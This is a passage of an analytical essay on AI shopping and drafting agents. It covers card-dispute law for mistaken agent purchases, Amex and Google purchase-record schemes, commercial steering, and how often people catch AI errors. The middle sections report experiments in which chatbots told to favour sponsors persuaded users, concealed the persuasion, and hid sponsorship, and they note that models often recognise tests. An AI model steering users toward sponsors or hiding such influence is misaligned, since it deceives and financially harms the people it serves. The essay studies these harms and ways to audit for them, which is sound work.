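A user who can't return the shoes can ask the card issuer to remove the charge. If the issuer agrees, it usually recovers the money from the shop by reversing the payment, which is called a chargeback. In the United States, the main rules for credit cards are in Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. Debit cards and wire transfers come under other rules.

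A user who claims that they never authorised the purchase will probably fail, because a purchase counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Apparent authority means, roughly, that the cardholder's conduct gave others good reason to think the buyer was acting for them. If the claim succeeded, the user would owe at most $50 under Regulation Z, and the card networks generally waive even that.

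The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, covers a close human parallel in its official commentary, *Comment for 1026.12*. If a cardholder gives a card to a relative or colleague who then goes beyond what the cardholder allowed, the cardholder is liable for any purchases the person makes before the cardholder tells the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

A court could conceivably treat an AI agent differently, because the commentary is about people and state law determines whether authority exists. Goodwin nevertheless considers it largely settled that, between users and their financial institutions, users are responsible for what an agent does with their credentials. On that view, the Adidas order is an authorised transaction, meaning that the law or a contract treats the payment as the user's own even if the agent made it by mistake. If a thief had ordered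 the same shoes online with only the stolen card details, the user would owe nothing.

The user has a better chance under the rules on billing errors, which let a consumer dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. The examples in the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* include the wrong goods, the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place. If the agent had ordered Nikes and the shop had sent Adidas, the user would have a strong case.

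In this example, however, the shop sent what the agent ordered. The user would have to argue that they never accepted the shoes. The CFPB's example is a consumer who refuses a delivery because the goods don't match the contract, but the Adidas pair matches the contract the agent made. State law decides what counts as acceptance, and a user who has accepted the goods can't use this rule to complain about their quality.

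Goodwin thinks the rule makes it easier for consumers to back out of an agent's purchase. That seems right for someone who refuses the parcel or leaves the shoes unworn, but a user would be unwise to count on it.

The procedure itself is fairly generous to the consumer:

- **Deadline:** The issuer must receive a written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. For an order placed on 3 March and a statement sent on 31 March, the deadline is 30 May, which is 88 days after the purchase.
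- **Evidence:** The user identifies the account and, as far as possible, explains the error and gives its date and amount. The issuer can ask for more but can't insist on a statement under penalty of perjury. The user doesn't have to contact the shop first.
- **Decision:** The issuer must resolve the dispute within two complete billing cycles, and in no more than 90 days. Until then the user can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer can't report it as overdue.

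After that period, the issuer can't take back a credit because the shop has found new evidence.

Issuers also have a separate obligation, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*. If a shop won't resolve a dispute, the cardholder can raise against the issuer any claim they could have raised against the shop, but only for the part of the price they still owe when they first complain. This probably wouldn't help with the Adidas shoes, because a shop that filled the order correctly has given the user no grounds for a claim.

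When a dispute succeeds, the shop normally loses the money, even if the agent made the mistake. Goodwin warns that buyers who just dislike an agent's choice have a reason to dispute the charge as a problem with acceptance or delivery. Shops with too many chargebacks also risk penalties or losing their card payment processor.

Merchants therefore have good reason to contest these disputes, and their evidence is improving. The e-commerce company Shopify began giving its merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders in November, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Visa also widened the purchase history that counts in a merchant's favour from 24 October, according to Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, advises them to keep proof of consent for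 each order, including the cart the user approved.

If the user had an even chance of winning a dispute over the final-sale shoes, r would be 0.5 and the expected net loss would be $42. Nobody has published a success rate for such disputes, so the even chance is only an illustration.

### American Express's promise to cover agent errors

In April 2026 American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, under which the card issuer would pay for an agent's mistake. This would help most when an agent buys the wrong shoes and the shop won't take them back. American Express summarizes the terms, which include several conditions, in *The next generation of commerce*.

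The purchase must be on a US credit card that American Express itself issued. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit, so an agent that only types a card number into a checkout page wouldn't qualify. American Express must also have received a customer-authenticated purchase intent from the agent. A purchase that deviates from that intent counts as an eligible error.

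The customer must first start a return with the shop, if possible. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges resulting directly from the error, which might include the $8 postage. This protection adds to the usual right to dispute a charge, but American Express can change the terms at any time.

The authenticated intent is the main evidence. Intent Intelligence, the system that records it, came out on 13 October. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) describes how it works. Software captures the instruction and its limits, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer approves them. The system then creates an identifier and a digital token that represents the approved instruction. The agent exchanges the token for a payment credential, which it uses in place of the card number, and the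 system checks the purchase against the approved terms. In the executive's Nike example, the check would block the wrong order before payment, so nobody would need a refund.

American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A user who asked for Nike trainers in size 9 has a clear claim when Adidas shoes arrive, but a user who asked for really nice trainers probably doesn't. The exclusion is understandable, since American Express would otherwise have to cover purchases that simply weren't to a customer's taste. But it leaves users unprotected on the kind of request where a biased choice of product is hardest to spot.

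The software can also drop details from a precise request when recording it. If the recorded intent was "white trainers, size 9, up to $90" and the user approved it without noticing that the brand was missing, the Adidas pair complies with it. The user should therefore check the recorded intent as carefully as the cart.

American Express also says it would protect shops from chargebacks when the agent was at fault (Mușat, 2026, *American Express's ACE Developer Kit*). The issuer would then absorb a loss that normally falls on the merchant. If somebody had compromised the agent, American Express would treat the purchase as fraud, not agent error.

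For the same $80 mistake, with d at 0.95 throughout, the remedies compare as follows.

| Outcome | Who pays for the refund | Share recovered (r) | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return accepted, user pays $8 postage | Shop | 0.9 | $11.60 |
| Final sale, no other remedy | Nobody | 0 | $80.00 |
| Final sale, even chance of winning a dispute | Shop, if the user wins | 0.5 | $42.00 |
| American Express covers the whole loss | American Express | 1 | $4.00 |

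Even full cover leaves the $4 from unnoticed errors.

American Express has not announced that the protection is live. Its summary describes what the company will do "in the future". In October, ABC Money reported that the full terms were still to come and that Intent Intelligence had no live integrations.

The company's agent tools got their first integration in November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for some US subscribers. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* says that users keep their existing card protections for eligible disputes, such as claims over defective items, but does not mention Agent Purchase Protection. Cardholders therefore can't yet count on special cover for an agent's mistake.

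### What purchase records prove

Other payment companies are also building records of what a user asked an agent to buy. These records should make it easier to work out what happened, but they don't require anyone to give a refund.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted a login permission that the user gave weeks earlier for other purposes.

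Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is meant to close part of this gap. It creates records of the limits the user approved and the information each company received. The user could then show that they had approved a search but not a purchase. But Luitel points out that AP2 does not determine who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the records or how anyone can retrieve them. A user could prove that the agent exceeded those limits and still have to find a shop, issuer or provider that is obliged to pay.

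Visa's rules have a similar limit. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. A company that complies is likely to avoid fines from the network. Its customers can still bring claims against it for breach of contract or for exceeding their instructions, but they have to do so themselves. Mastercard issues tokens that tie an agent to one user, which helps to show whose agent placed an order but not whether the user wanted the goods.

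A good record can also count against the user. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. This safeguard is useful because the user can still cancel at no cost. But if the user approves the Adidas pair without looking closely, the record shows that they authorised those exact shoes.

No record can settle a dispute over a condition that the user never stated. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight within all the user's limits but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could reasonably say that a usable ticket was an obvious requirement, and the provider could reasonably reply that nobody specified it. Buying a pair of trainers involves fewer unstated requirements than booking a flight, which is one reason an agent that buys a specified item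 is easier to hold to its instructions.

### Disputes so far, and the laws that apply

There is little data yet on disputes over agents' purchases. Infobae reported in October that American Express had seen no increase in disputes linked to these purchases. This is mildly reassuring, but few people were using agents to pay. A few months earlier, Maher had told the Fortune panel that customers could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase.

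Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Maruccia's *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year, now wants AI to take over*. That figure covers disputes of every kind. Those that involve agents may remain difficult to separate out because they use the standard reason codes, according to Chargeflow.

In an August survey by the payments company NMI, cited by ABC Money, 58% of respondents worried that an agent could buy the wrong item and 60% worried about overspending. Chargebacks911, which sells dispute management, has warned that the industry is launching agent payments without adequate ways to handle disputes. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports the warning but gives no count of such disputes, and Chargebacks911 has a commercial interest in the problem.

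No US law specifically covers an agent's mistaken purchase. The general rules, including Regulation Z, still apply, but somebody has to interpret them for a buyer that isn't a person. In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Juniper Research analyst Greenwood calls this a grey area, with plausible arguments for holding the consumer, the agent or the merchant responsible. The Consumer Bankers Association has pointed to possible gaps in the Truth in Lending Act. In Britain, Laurence Booth of the payments group Trust Payments told ABC Money that existing frameworks largely assume a human buyer.

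Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, a bill on consumer agents, on 21 July 2026. It would generally require agents with delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for unauthorised or mistaken agent conduct among the bill's open questions. Its example is a request for "a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected.

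A New York enforcement attorney argued at a banking conference in November that the companies that supply AI agents should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Under such a rule, the owner of the final-sale Adidas shoes could recover the $80 from the provider, and the shop that correctly filled the order would keep its money.

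## Choosing what to buy: commercial steering that users do not notice

Suppose the user gives a looser instruction this time, asking for comfortable walking trainers for at most $90. The agent buys an $85 pair from a brand that pays the agent's provider a commission, although a $60 pair from another shop would have suited the user just as well. The $85 pair fits and matches its description. The user wears it for two years without learning that the cheaper pair existed.

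This is commercial steering, an agent's favouring of options that pay its provider or a sponsor over those that suit the user. The gross loss is $25, less than a third of the $80 at stake when the agent ordered the wrong brand. But a user who asked for Nike can see that the box contains Adidas, whereas nothing in this box reveals the loss. Suppose one buyer in ten finds out in time, pays $8 to send the shoes back and buys the cheaper pair, recovering $17 of the $25. Then d is 0.1, r is 0.68, and the net loss is

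$25 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.68) = $23.30.

That is twice the $11.60 that the wrong shoes cost after recovery.

A billing dispute, American Express's promised cover or a purchase record would not help much either, because the shop sent what the agent ordered and the agent stayed within the user's limits.

### Credence goods

Economists sort goods by how easily a buyer can judge them. Buyers can judge search goods, such as staplers, before paying, but they can judge experience goods, such as restaurant meals, only afterwards. In "Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud" (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after purchase. One of their examples is removing an appendix, since the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased. Car repairs are often credence goods too, and the mechanic who diagnoses the fault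 usually also sells the repair.

The user can judge the trainers after a week of walking, but the recommendation is a credence good, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after the purchase. To judge it, the user would have to compare the trainers with all the pairs the agent passed over. The user delegated the shopping to avoid that work, and repeating the search to check on the agent would lose most of the time saved.

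Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that makes the difficulty precise. Let x be a product, u the user's preferences and c the situation, and let π be a commercial intervention, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor. The influence is

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c),

the chance that the agent picks x with the intervention, minus the chance that it would have picked x without it. If the agent would buy the $85 pair for 20% of similar users without the commission and for 45% with it, the influence is 25 percentage points. The user sees a single purchase, which is consistent with either figure.

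### An experiment with e-book buyers

In two preregistered experiments, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far a chatbot can steer shoppers and how many of them notice. They recruited 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, at an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the books and paid participants the price instead.)

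Software designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, at random. Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and participants who ignored the promotion would have picked one about 20% of the time. The researchers assigned each participant to one of five conditions:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
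| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

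Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the share of sponsored choices did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the search page and the neutral chatbot. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 points, enough to change the choice of about one participant in three. Salvi and colleagues ran the chatbot on five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b) and found no significant differences between them.

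The researchers had predicted that warnings and labels would reduce the effect. It fell by 5.7 points, which could be chance. They suggest that participants noticed the label on the book but didn't connect it to the chatbot's arguments. If so, the 35.1% may partly reflect people who saw the label but didn't count a labelled promotion as bias. More than half of the participants who were explicitly warned still chose a sponsored book.

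Hiding the persuasion made it weaker but harder to notice. Only 14.6% of participants reported any bias when the chatbot hid its persuasion, compared with 22.3% when it persuaded openly. Those who noticed open persuasion could usually name the promoted books. The low detection scores came mostly from people who suspected nothing. Salvi and colleagues had asked them about bias directly, minutes after they chose, whereas ordinary shoppers are not asked.

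The chatbots' methods help explain why so few people noticed. Under open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. The models also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted a sponsored choice better than any tactic for praising the sponsored ones. This is a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics. Outright false claims were rare, so a shopper who checked the facts about the chosen book would usually have found them correct, and would have had little reason to look again at a book the chatbot had made sound dull.

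The researchers told the models to persuade people, so the experiment shows what steering can do but not how common it is in real assistants. Participants saw several books and made the final choice themselves. A personal agent could steer more completely than these chatbots did, because it could buy something without showing the user the alternatives or needing to persuade them.

### Whether the harm is bounded

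A defender of average-case assurance can reasonably reply that the steering did little harm. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points in the three persuasion conditions. Participants seem to have been about as happy with the books they were steered to as with any others, and the most anyone could have lost was the value of a cheap e-book.

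This is fairly convincing for a single e-book, but the cash offer is a crude measure of harm. It compares the chosen book with a dollar, while the loss from steering is the difference in value between the chosen book and a better one. If the chatbot steers someone from a book they value at $5 to one they value at $2, they will keep the second book and still be $3 worse off. With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment would also often have missed a difference in keep rates smaller than about nine percentage points.

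Small losses add up over repeated purchases. Hidden persuasion raised the sponsored share by about 14 percentage points over the neutral chatbot. If an agent diverted 14% of a household's 200 purchases a year, or 28 purchases, at a loss of $5 each, the household would lose $140 a year. By comparison, the four wrong shoe orders cost $46.40 a year after recovery. These dollar figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such losses for groceries or shoes.

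A household will drop an agent that keeps sending the wrong groceries, but probably not one that overpays by a few dollars for good ones. Steering also consistently favours whoever pays for it, whereas random errors sometimes favour the user. At $140 a year each, a million such households would lose $140 million a year. That gives sponsors and providers a strong motive to steer, and few people would sue over $140.

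Retraining keeps losses down in Christiano's low-stakes argument, but it may not help here because users are unlikely to mark a steered purchase as an error. Participants who used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page, even when the chatbot was persuading them. A developer who trained on satisfaction ratings would get no signal that the steering should be removed, and might reinforce it.

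Steering is worse for expensive purchases, because a single steered choice can lose the user more money than they would tolerate losing in a year. In a flight-booking test that several researchers have used, the sponsored ticket costs $1,200 to $1,500 and a comparable one costs $500 to $700. At the midpoints of those ranges, one steered booking costs the user an extra $750, more than the household would lose to steered shopping in five years. Biased investment advice could cost even more. A spending cap helps only if the user knows roughly what the right price is. A $700 cap would rule out every sponsored ticket in that test, but a user who thinks $1,500 is normal would set a cap that allows them all.

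People who shop without an agent also see advertising, and an agent that steers a little might still find better prices than its user would have found alone. If the agent saves a household $300 a year and steering costs the household $140, the household gains from delegating. But the household cannot tell this agent from one that saves it $100 and costs it the same $140 through steering.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

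In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a flight-booking test to see what models do when a company's interests conflict with a user's. They had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a non-sponsored one at about half the price.

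Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Their developers have since replaced these models, so the exact rates are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the differences between models still suggest that training affects how readily a model puts a sponsor first.

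The models also favoured sponsors more when the user seemed rich. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose jobs suggested high incomes and 48.6% of those whose jobs suggested low incomes. An auditor who tested with only one kind of customer could therefore miss much of the steering.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average, but concealed the price much less often. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers so, as with the e-books, checking the facts would not have exposed the bias.

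*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on two older OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. The measured rate depends on the grader. On the same replies, the strictest of three AI graders counted 47% as sponsored recommendations and the most lenient counted 71%.

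A mild instruction was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo steer users toward sponsored options, and the amount of steering depended much more on the user's stated wealth than on the commission. When Maier and colleagues raised the stated commission from 1% to 20%, the sponsored share moved by at most seven points. It rose by about 80 points when they raised the user's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000.

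Instructions from the company can reduce steering, but not reliably. Telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer cut its rate from 45% to 26% in Maier and colleagues' tests. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini a similar instruction, the rates mostly went up, often to above 90%.

A request from the user worked much better. Maier and colleagues added a sentence to the user's message asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for the two OpenAI models. All three graders' ratings showed a similar fall.

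This advice is easy to follow and worth following, but the flight test suits it unusually well. The better flight was always on the list, and the options differed mainly in price. The sentence also supplied a rule for choosing, which made a vague request specific. The advice would help less with "comfortable trainers", because no column of the table shows which pair is most comfortable, and it can't help when the agent leaves the better pair out of the table.

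Comparison shopping also does little for a user who needs money urgently. In another experiment, a sponsor offered payday loans and the user said they were in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Taking a promoted loan could start a cycle of debt for that user, which would not be a bounded harm.

### What the main assistants allow

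No company with a major assistant has announced that it lets advertisers pay to change the assistant's answers. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' public documents in May 2026 and found that paid advertising generally appeared as labelled units, separate from the generated answer. The table combines their review with later changes.

| Assistant | Advertising and product placement |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers on the Free and Go plans; none on the dearer plans |
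| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Labelled ads around AI answers and, in some cases, within them |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line linking them to the conversation |
| Meta AI | Shopping help, with no paid placement disclosed; chats may shape ads on Meta's other services |
| Perplexity | Product listings in which advertisers cannot pay to appear |
| Claude | No ads and no unsolicited product placements |

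OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers can't shape, rank or alter answers. By default, the model can't see the ads that appear under its replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) says that a second language model reads the conversation and nominates ads, so that a fault in the ad system doesn't delay the answer.

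This design addresses the danger the e-book experiment exposed, because the model that gives the advice is not instructed to promote anyone. Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators might require such a separation. For now, users have to rely on OpenAI's own description of the design.

The policies are also changing quickly. In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. The help page now lists advertisers' bids as a factor alongside relevance. OpenAI began to accept some health and finance advertisers in August, though it still keeps ads out of personal health conversations. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March. None of these changes lets a sponsor alter an answer, but a user who read the rules in February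 would no longer know how the ads work. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in $1 billion in annualized revenue.

Google places ads closer to the advice. According to Google, when AI Mode, its conversational search, recommends a list of products such as language apps for a trip, an advertiser can appear on that list as a "Highlighted Answer". The entry is labelled "Sponsored". This form of disclosure made little difference to the e-book buyers, although Google's format doesn't involve a chatbot arguing for the product. In October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* that ads in AI Mode were spreading to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Nigeria, with Britain, Brazil and Mexico to follow by the end of the year.

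Rules about ads are not enough for agents that complete purchases, because a provider that takes a commission on each sale has a reason to favour some sellers even if it shows no ads. Users therefore need to know how the provider earns money from a purchase, as well as whether it runs ads.

### Who could detect steering

Steering is easier to catch by sampling than the rare disasters that the grocery test missed, because it has to happen often to be worth a sponsor's money. But no single purchase reveals it. A grader who checks each order against the user's instruction will pass the $85 trainers every time, so s, the grader's chance of catching the failure, is zero. To detect steering, testers have to compare many choices made with sponsorship against many made without it.

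Suppose sponsored products would make up 20% of an agent's choices without steering, and steering raises this to 25%. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of choices needed in each arm is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.25, n is about 1,090 per arm. An auditor can collect that many by sending an agent automated requests. A user who makes 200 purchases a year would need almost 11 years to collect enough for both arms, and would also need a version of the agent with no sponsors for comparison. Even a user who knew that the unsteered share was exactly 20% would need about 530 purchases, which would take more than two and a half years, long after the return period on the first purchases had ended.

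The size of the effect makes a large difference to the work involved:

| Share of sponsored choices | Choices needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 26.8% against 61.2% (neutral chatbot and open persuasion) | 29 |
| 26.8% against 40.7% (neutral chatbot and hidden persuasion) | about 180 |
| 20% against 25% | about 1,090 |
| 20% against 21% | about 25,600 |

A provider that steered users as crudely as the chatbots in the e-book experiment did would be easy to expose. Shifting their choices by one percentage point is much safer for the provider and could still be profitable across millions of purchases.

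The comparison arm is the hardest part to obtain. The provider could run its agent with and without sponsorship, or assign sponsors at random as Salvi and colleagues did, but it has little reason to publish an unflattering result. An outsider could compare an ad-supported plan with an ad-free one, though this would miss any steering that affects both. Another option is to track how often the agent picks a brand before and after the brand starts paying, provided its prices and the model stay the same. The auditor should also vary how wealthy the test customers appear, and make the requests look real, since models often recognise tests.

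Outsiders have already audited some assistants. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tests whether models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google favour themselves when users ask which AI system to use. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examined who sees ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost plans. Outsiders can record an ad that appears on screen, but they can't directly observe whether an answer would have been different without a sponsor. Auditing for steering therefore requires the provider's cooperation or a good substitute for it.

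Rival sellers might notice the steering first, because they have sales figures and a motive to complain. A regulator with the power to demand system prompts and commission agreements could also look for an instruction to favour sponsors. Finding one might be enough to establish steering without statistics.

Even a successful audit would not tell individual users what they had lost. If the sponsored share rose from 20% to 25%, then one in five of the sponsored purchases happened because of the steering, but the figures don't identify which ones. The owner of the $85 trainers could show only a 20% chance that the agent had steered that purchase. An audit can still protect future buyers by making the provider stop, and it could support a payment to all affected customers. But it does little for the usual refund, in which one person returns one item.

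### Running an open model instead

A user can avoid the provider's incentive by running an open-weight model on their own computer or a rented server. No company then earns a commission from the agent's choices, and the user writes the system prompt. Open-weight models can also favor a sponsor when a company instructs them to. In Maier and colleagues' tests, the rate at which they recommended the sponsored flight ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. A user who runs the model can leave that instruction out.

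Bias from training remains, because a model may prefer brands praised in its training data, or a developer could deliberately train it to favour a partner's products. The design of a page can also influence a model. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate graphical interfaces, using six leading models from three companies. Nudges designed for people, such as preselected defaults, swayed the agents too. More reasoning changed which nudges worked but didn't remove the bias. A shop that preselects expensive delivery might therefore sway a user's agent as easily as it would sway the user.

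Sellers can also write their pages to attract agents. Qiu and Mei cite work in which changes to a seller's product descriptions shifted its market share among shopping agents. A small industry already sells this service as "generative engine optimisation". In the Straits Times' *New world for users and brands as ads hit AI chatbots*, the head of the French firm GetMint says it has identified 90 rules for making content that AI systems value and has 100 clients, including the fashion brand Lacoste. Some of the techniques, such as keeping product information structured and up to date, are useful to shoppers. But an agent that responds to them will favour sellers who are good at optimisation, whether or not their products are better.

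Ad labels may protect a personal agent better than they protect people. In a review of earlier experiments, *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports that a "Sponsored" label makes an agent less likely to choose an item, although the effect weakens when the system prompt tells the agent that it works for a booking platform. The effect would be stronger for an agent that works only for its user, but it wouldn't help against optimised product pages, which carry no such label.

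An open model is at least easier to audit. Anyone can give it the same product pages with the brand names swapped and count how often its choice changes. The model stays the same until the user replaces it, so one audit can serve everyone who runs that version. No provider can change the instructions after the audit. But the user still has to find products through a search engine or shop, and the agent can't choose a $60 pair of trainers that isn't in the results.

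## Drafting text for a person to review

Drafting seems to suit average-case assurance better than shopping does. The agent writes a letter, the user reads it, and nothing happens until the user sends it. Correcting a mistake before then usually takes seconds, so r is close to 1, the net loss is about L(1 − d), and the user's protection depends almost entirely on d. The detection window closes when the user presses send, because the recipient then has a copy.

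### What a reader can see

A user can tell immediately that a drafted letter is too long, sounds cold or gets the recipient's name wrong. Other mistakes are harder to see because they look like ordinary text. An invented source has a believable title, a wrong figure looks much like the right one, and nothing in the draft shows that a caveat is missing. To catch these mistakes, the user has to open the source, look up the figure or think of what the draft should have included.

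Records from Stanford's clinics fit this distinction. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) covers 1,570 model-drafted replies to patients, of which clinicians used only 132. A second model labelled an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded. Wrong names and a lack of empathy were rarer in the drafts they used, but those drafts were slightly more likely to miss a case that needed escalating (by 1.1 percentage points) or to leave out safety instructions (by 0.4 points).

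The increase in omissions is weak evidence, since 1.1 percentage points of 132 drafts is one or two messages. The labelling model also matched a physician's labels exactly on only half of the 100 messages used to check it, and clinicians may have fixed some errors before sending. But there is good reason to expect the pattern, because spotting an omission means recognising what is absent, as *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out.

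### How often people catch mistakes

The clearest measurement for wrong facts comes from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to each judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made the wrong ones plausible. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

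The averages Irons and colleagues report imply that the groups caught about 74%, 81% and 41% of the wrong answers respectively. The group with the AI explanation was the fastest, taking 25 seconds an answer compared with 46 for the group with the full article, and was just as confident. The explaining model was prompted to justify each answer, which may have made its explanations unusually misleading, but an agent that defends its own draft would pose much the same problem.

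Ordinary users probably do worse than the first two groups did. The participants knew their task was to find errors, and the researchers excluded articles for which people hadn't opened enough of the supporting material.

In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) watched 30 novices edit drafts of audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Some drafts came from a bare prompt and others from a prompt with professional guidelines. In a paper-folding video, the better draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Both drafts of a cooking video left out an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which appeared prominently on screen.

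| Mistake and conditions | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer, relevant paragraphs shown | about 81% |
| Wrong answer, full article available | about 74% |
| Wrong answer, AI explanation shown | about 41% |
| Missing ingredient, better draft | 5 of 8 editors |
| Missing ingredient, weaker draft | 1 of 6 editors |
| Wrong angle, better draft | 1 of 13 editors |

These results suggest that d is roughly 0.75 for a wrong fact when the user has the source open, and between 0.1 and 0.6 for subtle errors and omissions. For visible errors, 0.9 seems reasonable. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of about 88%, and misheard words often look wrong on the page. A user who only skims may still catch most visible errors, but d is then close to zero for an invented source or a wrong figure.

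Reviewers do better when they already know what the text should say. *Ambient AI Scribes to Create Educational Feedback Notes for Medical Students*, a randomised trial, found eight mischaracterisations and two hallucinations in 117 pieces of AI-drafted feedback. The instructors corrected most of these errors before submitting the feedback.

Survey results differ on how many people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. Both findings can be true, since the same person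 may check on some occasions and not on others.

A second AI system can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which matter because a user who sees too many will start ignoring them.

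### Whether people check less as drafts improve

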